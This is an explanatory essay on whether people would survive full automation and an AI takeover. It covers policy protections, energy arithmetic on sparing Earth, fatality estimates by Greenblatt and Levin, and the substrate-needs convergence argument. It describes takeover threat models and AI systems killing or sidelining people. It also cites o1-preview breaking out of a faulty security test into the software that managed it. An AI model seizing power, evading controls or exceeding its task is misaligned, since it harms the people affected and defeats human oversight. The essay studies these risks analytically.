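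Pensions are another reason to doubt that governments support only people who work. Rich countries spend about 8% of GDP on pensions, mostly for people who have stopped working. Pension spending has political support because pensioners vote and younger workers expect to need pensions themselves. Votes could protect people in the same way after full automation if elections still decided who held power. Whether they would is unknown, because no government has yet been able to do without both human soldiers and human taxpayers.

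In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people react to what they expect AI to do, and may organise against it long before it can replace them. He thinks scenarios without serious conflict or collective resistance are unrealistic.

The hundreds of local pauses on American data centres support Jedlička's view. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would weaken as companies and governments stopped needing people. Both claims could be true if resistance is strong early on and much weaker after automation. Jedlička's view is not very reassuring either, because he expects the social conflict itself to be a major danger.

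### Starvation that nobody intends

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all people, including one in which nobody has that goal. The paper presents this scenario as a possibility to prevent, not as a forecast.

Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to see them as friends. Some countries grant them legal rights, and later the right to vote and hold office. By 2030, robots are joining the workforce as legal persons and soon do most of the producing and consuming. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that harms people but not machines also rises. People protest, but robots outnumber them and kill those who turn violent. Within a few years of the end of farming,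 most of the remaining people starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

The dates seem too early, but the order of events is more important. Robots don't break the law in order to take the farmland. They first gain enough votes and money to decide what the law permits. The following decisions would all have to go wrong:

- Legislatures let robots own property and vote, with no limit on how many new voters a factory can make.
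- Planning authorities almost everywhere let owners convert farmland, even though deserts could supply about 100 TW.
- Governments allow pollution at levels that kill people.
- Nobody with money or power, including the robots, pays to keep people fed.

The first decision could matter sooner than it appears. If robots made up 2% of voters and their number doubled every two years, they would outnumber human voters in about 11 years, or in less than six if their number doubled every year.

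The last failure is the hardest to believe. Growing everyone's food from electricity would take about 4 TW, which would cost $3.5 trillion a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 3% of today's world output and 0.03% of an economy a hundred times as large. The robots in the scenario also promise to donate their earnings to charity. For people to starve, almost every government, owner and charity would have to refuse to pay for the food or be unable to deliver it.

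However, these failures wouldn't be independent. If each of the four had a 1 in 5 chance and they were unrelated, the chance of all four would be 1 in 625. But if losing political control made the other three almost certain, it would be close to 1 in 5. These odds are illustrative, but they show why keeping political control matters more than any single rule about farmland or pollution.

### Comparing the protections

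Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by getting around it. Countries that impose strict rules could also fall behind those that don't.

| Protection | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed | Pressure from other states |
|---|---|---|---|
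| Public ownership of land or its rent | Landless people being too poor to bid for food | Farmland, wildlife and the climate | Weak, because land can't move |
| Tax on energy | Poverty and some waste heat | People whose government keeps the money | Strong, because industry can move |
| Tax on computing | Poverty | Land and energy that factories and mines use | Very strong, because data can cross borders |
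| Reserved land and water | Loss of the means to grow food | People who can't get the food, and heat or pollution from outside | Moderate, and stronger in wartime |
| Constitutional guarantees | A passing majority or lobby taking people's share | People whose courts lose control of the police and army | Moderate, and severe if a rival can conquer the country |

If a solar company would pay $3,500 a year to rent a hectare and the government takes 80% of that, the owner still keeps $700, so the land stays in use and the company pays no more than before. If another country cut the same tax, its landowners would gain but its solar companies wouldn't, so states have little reason to undercut each other. In Barnett's example, with output a hundred times today's, an 80% tax on land rents would raise about $112,000 per person. Countries without land in demand for machines would receive much less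 unless others shared the revenue.

But a tax on land's market value could also push farmers out. The wheat farmer would owe the same $2,800 a hectare as the solar company, although the farm can pay only $250 in rent. To keep the land in food production, a government would have to exempt it from the tax or reserve it for farming.

A tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity would have raised about $24 billion in 2025, or $3 for each person on Earth. If data centres used 100 TW, it would raise about $5,500 per person a year if the tax didn't reduce use. But it would reduce use, because 5 cents is more than the solar company in the earlier example charges for the power. The tax would also cost a 1 GW site almost $440 million a year, giving its owner good reason to move to a country without it. A tax on computing alone would miss most of the energy use in Binder's model,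 where heavy industry accounts for most of the growth.

Reserving farmland protects food supplies more directly. Growing enough wheat for everyone would take about 530 million hectares, plus the rain or irrigation rights that go with them. If output and rents both rose 500-fold, as in Barnett's example, leaving this land to farmers would mean giving up about $66 trillion a year. That is about 0.1% of the $56,000 trillion the world would then produce each year, so society could easily afford it. But the owner of a single 100-hectare farm would gain $12.5 million a year from an exemption, and could spend a lot on lobbying for one. The government would also have to make sure that the grain reached people who had no money, since a reserve doesn't stop owners from selling the harvest to the highest bidder.

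A constitution could guarantee each person a percentage of land rents and enough electricity for food and cooling. It could also guarantee that people keep the deciding vote in elections, however many machines there were. These guarantees would depend on the people or machines that enforce them. Shulman suggests that robot police could answer to a parliament or a wider electorate as well as to a president. He also suggests requiring a supermajority to approve how the most capable AI systems are trained, and giving supreme courts immediate authority over disputes.

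Governments would need to settle these rules early. If the machine economy doubled every two years, it would quadruple between elections four years apart. A government that came to power with an army of people could have an army of machines by the end of its term, and could refuse to leave office.

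## What AI systems indifferent to people would leave them

Taxes, quotas and constitutions protect people only as long as somebody can make the machines comply. This section considers the case in which AI systems have seized effectively all power and nobody can overrule them or switch them off. A system is indifferent to people if its goals give no weight to whether they live or die. It would have no reason to give up resources to spare them, but sparing them might take very few. Much of the debate is about whether that would be enough to save people.

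### The billionaire's $77

Some supporters of fast AI development say that superintelligent systems would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered them in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. He starts from the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. With *R* for the Earth's radius and *d* for its distance from the Sun, this is

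$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{6.4\times10^{6}\ \text{m}}{1.5\times10^{11}\ \text{m}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

A system whose Dyson swarm caught all the Sun's light would therefore give up less than a billionth of its energy by letting the Earth keep its share. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a Frenchman with about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send it to you because he has no reason to. Even if he gave away his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, which is far fewer than the number of things he could spend it on.

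The comparison shows that needing only a little sunlight isn't enough to ensure that people get it. It doesn't show that an AI system would have no reason to leave them any, which Yudkowsky argues separately. He also says that an AI system that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies run on 800 GW, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

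Yudkowsky compares hoping to buy sunlight from AI systems to planning to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Arnault might enjoy the Oreo more than he would miss the $77, but he could buy one in a shop for much less. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could trade for sunlight, because it assumes that both sides go on existing, and a powerful system could take the sunlight without trading for it.

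About 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth. If collectors turned a quarter of it into electricity, that could power enough of today's chips to match the computing power of more than 50,000 human brains for every living person. To outbid AI systems for that sunlight, people would have to offer something that systems with so much computing power couldn't produce themselves. Knowledge of human history and biology might qualify, but a system would need to copy it only once.

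### Why a system might take everything

The argument also depends on the system trying to capture all the sunlight rather than stopping at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect this. If one of OpenAI's systems escaped and ran quietly on a single small solar panel, the company would consider it a failed product and train a replacement.

He also thinks that training AI on hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a program and find hidden text, but a fault in the test had stopped the program from starting. The model got into the software that managed the test, started a new copy of the program and made it print the text. This is good evidence that such models look for ways round obstacles, but weak evidence that they seek unlimited resources, because the task had a definite end.

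He argues more generally that modest goals may not keep a system modest. A lazy system could satisfy its goals by building an ambitious one. A system with a hundred goals would keep expanding if even one had no upper limit. Likewise, if one of a hundred systems had a goal that led it to expand, it would do so unless the others stopped it.

### What different kinds of survival would cost

Keeping people alive could mean anything from feeding them in shelters to preserving the whole living planet. The table shows the power each option requires, that power as a share of the Sun's output, and the same share of Arnault's fortune.

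| What people would keep | Power | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion bodies, before farming losses | 0.8 TW | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
| Cooled shelters and food made from electricity | 8 TW | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.4 cents |
| All the energy people use now | 20 TW | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.9 cents |
| The sunlight that cropland and pasture absorb | 5,449 TW | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | $2.40 |
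| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174,000 TW | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |

Leaving the Earth its full sunlight would mean giving up about 20,000 times as much energy as running the shelters. A system that cared about people just enough to feed them might therefore still block the planet's sunlight.

The $77 could also be too low, depending on where the collectors are. The Sun is much wider than the Earth, so a gap in collectors halfway between them would have to be about 700,000 km across for everyone on the Earth's sunlit side to see the whole Sun. About five millionths of the Sun's output would pass through it, and most of that light would miss the Earth. More collectors farther out could catch the light that missed, which would bring the cost back down towards the figure in the table.

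People would probably face other dangers before a swarm blocked the Sun. If energy use doubled every two years, heat from fusion could warm the Earth by 3 °C about 75 years before machines used the Sun's whole output. To spare people, AI systems would therefore first have to limit industry on Earth, which would mainly slow their growth.

### The cost of delay

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, estimated how much an AI system would lose by sparing people in an online exchange with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay a fast industrial expansion by closer to a month than a year. Overall, he thought an AI system would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing people.

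Cosmology supports the idea that a month would matter little in the very long run. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A spacecraft leaving now at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are about 17 billion light years away today, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about

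$$\frac{3}{17\ \text{billion}} \approx \frac{1}{6\ \text{billion}}$$

of everything within reach, and a month's delay loses about one part in 70 billion. For a system that planned to settle other galaxies, this would far outweigh the Earth's sunlight, which is less than a billionth of the output of a single star.

The same month could be very expensive for a system that cared about the near future.

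| What the system values | Loss from a month's delay |
|---|---|
| Everything it can ever reach | 1 part in 70 billion |
| Future gains, discounted by 5% a year | 0.4% |
| Its size on a given date, if it doubles every two years | 3% |
| Its size on a given date, if it doubles every 16 days | 73% |

The 16-day doubling is Binder's limit for an energy supply built from thin plastic solar film, so the last row is an extreme case. The 3% loss could still decide a war between two equally matched systems. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason people would die after an AI takeover. Going a few days faster could give one AI system a much larger share, even though it gains little for all of them together.

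### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to put numbers on these possibilities in 2025. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that about half of all living people would die on average if AI systems took over, with about a 25% chance that everyone would. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He identifies three causes of death:

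- **Fighting for control.** An AI system might kill people to win power or to keep it, and failed attempts could also kill many.
- **Industrial expansion.** Factories and power stations could make the Earth unlivable.
- **Aims that involve people.** People feature heavily in AI training, so a system might end up wanting to change or replace them.

Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Hostile aims add perhaps an 8% chance of mass deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. If industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, he expects the fight for control to kill about a quarter of people on average.

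He thinks very slight concern for people could prevent most of the deaths from industrial expansion, which is why he isn't more pessimistic about it. Sparing people in some form would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. He gives an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a small motive to spare them, and a 20% chance that this motive wouldn't be enough. His estimates imply roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that slight concern saves most people from industrial expansion.

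The motive might fail if rival systems were racing each other, or if a system were too impatient to wait even a month. A system might also never get round to something it cared about so little, just as people and companies neglect many easy things they mildly want to do. Greenblatt adds that an impatient system would be less likely to seize power and more willing to make a deal with people.

Trade could give an AI system a reason to spare people it didn't care about. It might expect to meet aliens who would pay for living people. More speculatively, it might engage in what philosophers call acausal trade, sparing people because it predicted that some distant civilisation would do something it wanted in return, even though the two could never communicate.

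In later comments, Greenblatt said that about 60% of his confidence in a small motive came from trade. That is a lot of confidence to base on undiscovered aliens and unobserved bargains. A commenter on the Redwood Research post put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%, including the prospect of trade. With 12% instead of Greenblatt's 85%, the chance that this motive saves people would be roughly 10% rather than 70%. Greenblatt has since become somewhat more pessimistic, raising his estimate of the chance of extinction through industrial expansion from 15% to about 25%.

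### Shelters, or a living Earth

Survival in Greenblatt's sense could be grim. A system with very slight concern for people might still boil the oceans and destroy nearly all other life while keeping people in shelters. It might also scan their brains and run them as computer programs (uploads). He estimates that uploads might take about a trillionth of a system's long-run resources. Shelters would take more, and keeping the Earth alive would take even more, though probably less than a billionth.

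He suggests that machines could expand until they could build shelters, pause while they moved people in, and then continue. Moving eight billion people in a month would mean moving about 270 million a day, some 20 times as many as the world's airlines carry. If the shelters took 50 tonnes of material per person, they would use 400 billion tonnes, or about 13 years of the world's present concrete production. An economy a hundred times as large could make that much in seven weeks.

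It is just about plausible that machines could build the shelters in time. At a hundred times today's energy use, heat from fusion would eventually warm the Earth by about 3 °C, so most people would still be alive when the machines were able to build them. But a system would have to start building before the heat became deadly, and people would have to agree to move or be forced to.

Preserving the Earth would require a system to move most of its growth into space early. Greenblatt thinks this would delay the system by less than three years, and probably by less than one. That estimate may be too low if the first self-copying factories on the Moon are slow to build. But even with a ten-year delay, the system would lose only about one part in 600 million of everything within reach, which would hardly matter to a patient system.

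A month's delay would lose only a tiny share of the stars within reach, but that is still several billion stars if there are a few billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each. A system that compared the Earth directly with those stars would let people die unless it valued them more than the stars. But a system that set aside a billionth of whatever it had for people would readily accept the delay, since the loss is less than a billionth. Greenblatt has this second kind of concern in mind, and it is far from obvious that training would produce it.

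### Whether slight concern would protect actual people

Christiano argues that it wouldn't be so strange for AI systems to care slightly about people. People have some regard for cows, fish and other creatures that can't bargain with them, and he thinks they would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what those creatures want. A trillionth of the world economy is only about $100 a year. AI systems also learn from human writing, and companies train them to treat people well. He therefore thinks it unreasonable to be nearly certain that a system would care less than a trillionth as much about people as about everything else.

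One kind species isn't enough to tell how common kindness is among possible minds, but it makes near-certainty that kindness is rare hard to justify. Human kindness has also protected animals poorly. Countries spend billions of dollars a year on conservation, yet people keep driving species to extinction, usually because they want the land. Sparing those species costs far more than a billionth of what people own, though, so their case isn't equivalent to that of AI systems sparing people.

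Soares accepts that a system might end up with weak preferences about people, but doubts that those preferences would favour the people who actually exist. There are many ways to care about somebody, and most could go wrong when a very capable system acted on them. The system might grant people's wishes even when this ruined them, or reshape people into something it liked better.

Suppose a system valued conversations with contented people. A living person in a shelter needs about 1,000 W for food and cooling, while chips 200 times more energy-efficient than today's could match the computing power of a brain on 0.5 W. The system could run 2,000 simulated people, designed to be easy to please, on the power needed to keep one living person alive. These simulations would satisfy its preference very well, so it would not need anyone now living.

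Christiano replies that helping people in a way they would hate as much as death is an odd way to care about them. Somebody who tries to help a weaker creature and sees that it plainly objects would normally try something else. This argument works well for a system that cares about what people themselves want, but not for one that, as in the example, only likes having something human-like around.

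The exchange moved Soares a little towards thinking that a system might keep people and change them rather than kill them. He also accepts that a system might store scans of people's minds and sell the scans to aliens, but he counts that as death. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree partly about what counts as survival. Greenblatt counts uploading as death only if the person objects to it and would still object after thinking it over.

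### Whether people would fight

John Clark Levin objected in 2026 that industrial expansion is unlikely to kill people by accident, because they would fight back. People who learned that the oceans were about to boil would try to destroy the machines. They might win early on, but if they didn't, the AI system would have a reason to kill them deliberately, even if it had been indifferent to them before.

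Levin therefore expects either few deaths or almost total extinction. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Armies, hospitals, power grids and factories might likewise protect people until they failed, and then deaths could rise very quickly.

The analogy with passengers in one aircraft is only rough, because a population is spread over a whole planet. Plagues and wars have often killed a large part of a population and left the rest alive. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. But unlike a disease, an AI system might search for the survivors if they threatened it.

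Levin puts the chance of extinction, or of a few survivors kept as though in a zoo, at 29%. He gives 8% to outcomes in which AI kills between 1 and 99% of people, and 63% to those in which it kills fewer than 1%. He then says that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That figure seems to count only the outcomes in the first two groups, whose chances add up to 37%:

$$\frac{0.29 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 0.5}{0.37} \approx 0.89$$

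This assumes that every takeover kills at least 1% of people. If takeovers that kill almost no one made up 13 of the 63 percentage points in the last group, the average would fall to about 66%.

Levin's objection is strongest if AI systems try to take control before they are powerful enough to do it safely, because resistance matters most while they are still vulnerable. A system that gained control gradually might never give people a clear moment to fight, and one that was already far stronger could guard them instead of killing them. On Binder's figures for replacing a worker with a robot and computing, each guard would use about 340 W. One for every living person would use about 2.7 TW, less than a hundred-trillionth of the Sun's output. Greenblatt expects weaker systems to kill more people during a takeover, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise.

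### Machines that change regardless of their goals

The arguments so far depend on an AI system's goals. The philosopher Forrest Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen argue that even goals that were good at first wouldn't protect people for long. Their theory, substrate-needs convergence, is that machines would come to create the conditions needed by their substrate, the physical material they are made of.

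*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, limits it to machine ecosystems that sustain themselves entirely without people. It concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it. Will Petillo sets out the reasoning in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*:

1. No system can completely observe, predict and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, improves or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent system can't foresee.
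3. Some parts therefore start to grow in ways the system didn't intend.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over ones that stick to the original goals.
5. Stopping this would take more control than any system could ever have.
6. The parts that best meet their own needs gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines would outcompete living things.
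9. So the machines eventually destroy all life, whatever goals they started with.

Polluting settings could spread among automated factories even if no system chose to pollute. Suppose thousands of these factories must filter their waste water, and a software fault leaves one filter running at half power. If no inspector notices, that factory will save a little energy, build slightly more machines than the others and pass on its settings to new factories.

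In the factory example, settings that happen to produce more factories become more common, without anything needing to seek resources. This differs from the more familiar worry that an AI system would seek resources because they help with almost any goal.

### Whether control could keep up

Petillo aims only to show that the argument is plausible and doesn't say whether he believes it. The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, whose proof he leaves out of his summary. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, by Ellen, likewise asserts that no internal control could correct all the ways machines' effects on the environment help them spread.

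A simple model shows what would have to be true. Suppose one factory in a million has the faulty filter. Factories with the fault grow faster by a rate *s*, while inspectors find and repair them at a rate *r*. After *t* years, the ratio of faulty factories to sound ones is

$$10^{-6}\,e^{(s-r)t}$$

If *s* is 5% a year and nobody repairs anything, faulty factories become as common as sound ones after about 280 years. Landry estimates that this process would cause extinction throughout the ecosystem in less than 500 years, which is the same order of magnitude. If inspectors repair 6% of faulty factories a year, however, the fault dies out, because it spreads only while *s* is larger than the repair rate *r*.

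Landry and Ellen's best reply is that inspection is a form of selection. It removes the faults it can detect and leaves the ones it misses. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way. But an intelligent system could look for new kinds of fault and redesign its inspections. The theory holds only if faults keep escaping detection indefinitely, and neither Petillo's summary nor Ellen's proves that they would.

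A system can control something without predicting it completely. Petillo compares the world to three bodies in orbit around each other, where a tiny error in a forecast grows until the forecast is useless. Yet engineers steer a spacecraft through the solar system by measuring its position and correcting its course. The same approach can work for pollution if a system measures it often enough and acts before the damage becomes permanent.

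Petillo also compares runaway machine parts to cancer cells that escape the immune system. Elephants are some evidence that control doesn't have to get worse as a system grows. They have about a hundred times as many cells as people but don't get cancer more often, partly because they have extra copies of a gene that suppresses tumours. But an elephant has to control its cells for only several decades, while a machine civilisation might have to control its factories for as long as it lasted.

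In the discussion of Petillo's essay, a defender of the theory cites the Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight in 2024 after workers left out the bolts. The accident shows that small mistakes can get past several layers of checks. It also shows how people correct them, since regulators grounded similar aircraft and airlines inspected them. Mistakes in aviation have continued, but flying has not become steadily more dangerous.

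### Does "eventually" mean never safe?

Roman Yen's summary of Landry's work, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, says that keeping AGI safe from outside is strictly impossible in the long term. With a fixed 0.1% chance of disaster each year, people would have a 50% chance of surviving for 700 years and almost none of surviving for 10,000. But if the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 87%. To prove that disaster is certain, Landry would have to show that the risk can't keep falling like this.

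The claim that machines and living things need incompatible conditions is also too strong. Making chips takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, but people can work in chip factories because the equipment contains both. Computers run well in air that people can breathe. A machine economy could ruin the Earth through heat, land use and pollution, but its machines could work on a planet that supports life.

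Other critics ask why machines wouldn't leave for space. Ellen answers that a population of machines doesn't make one collective decision, and those that stayed would take over the resources left behind. This is a good reply if nobody enforces a boundary around the Earth. If some machines did enforce one, the outcome would again depend on whether they could find and stop intruders fast enough.

A system that cared about people might also discover the problem itself. It could ban factories from changing their own designs, keep industry away from inhabited places or shut itself down. Defenders of the theory reply that a system might prefer to keep pursuing other goals. This reply weakens their claim that people would die whatever the system's goals were, because a system that put people first might still protect them.

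Selection is more worrying when AI systems compete openly. If one system spared farmland and its rival covered farmland with solar panels, the rival could grow faster and win, even if neither system had hidden faults. This could happen within a few years, whereas the slow drift Landry describes might take centuries. Christiano's concern about conflict and Landry's about selection overlap here, although Christiano thinks systems able to cooperate could avoid the race.

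### Physics, motives and timing

| Disagreement | What it is mainly about |
|---|---|
| How much energy and delay it would take to spare people | Physics |
| Whether any control system could hold back selection forever | Physics |
| Whether an AI system would give up even a billionth of its resources for people | Motives |
| Whether slight concern would protect living people or lead to replacements | Motives |
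| Whether an AI system would gain control before people could fight back | Timing |
| Whether rival systems would agree to slow down before they ruined the Earth | Motives and timing |

The share of resources an AI would give up by sparing people is the least disputed part of the question. Yudkowsky's figure for sunlight and Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates for delay all come to around a billionth of the available resources or less. Experiments on today's models could provide some evidence about motives, for example by testing whether a model gives up part of its reward to avoid harming someone its instructions don't mention. The results might not hold for a system with far more power, since no model has ever had the chance to take all of Earth's resources.

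Timing could matter even if a system's motives were good enough. A system willing to spend a month building shelters can't save anyone if a rival overheats the planet first, or if people attack it before it can defend itself without killing them.
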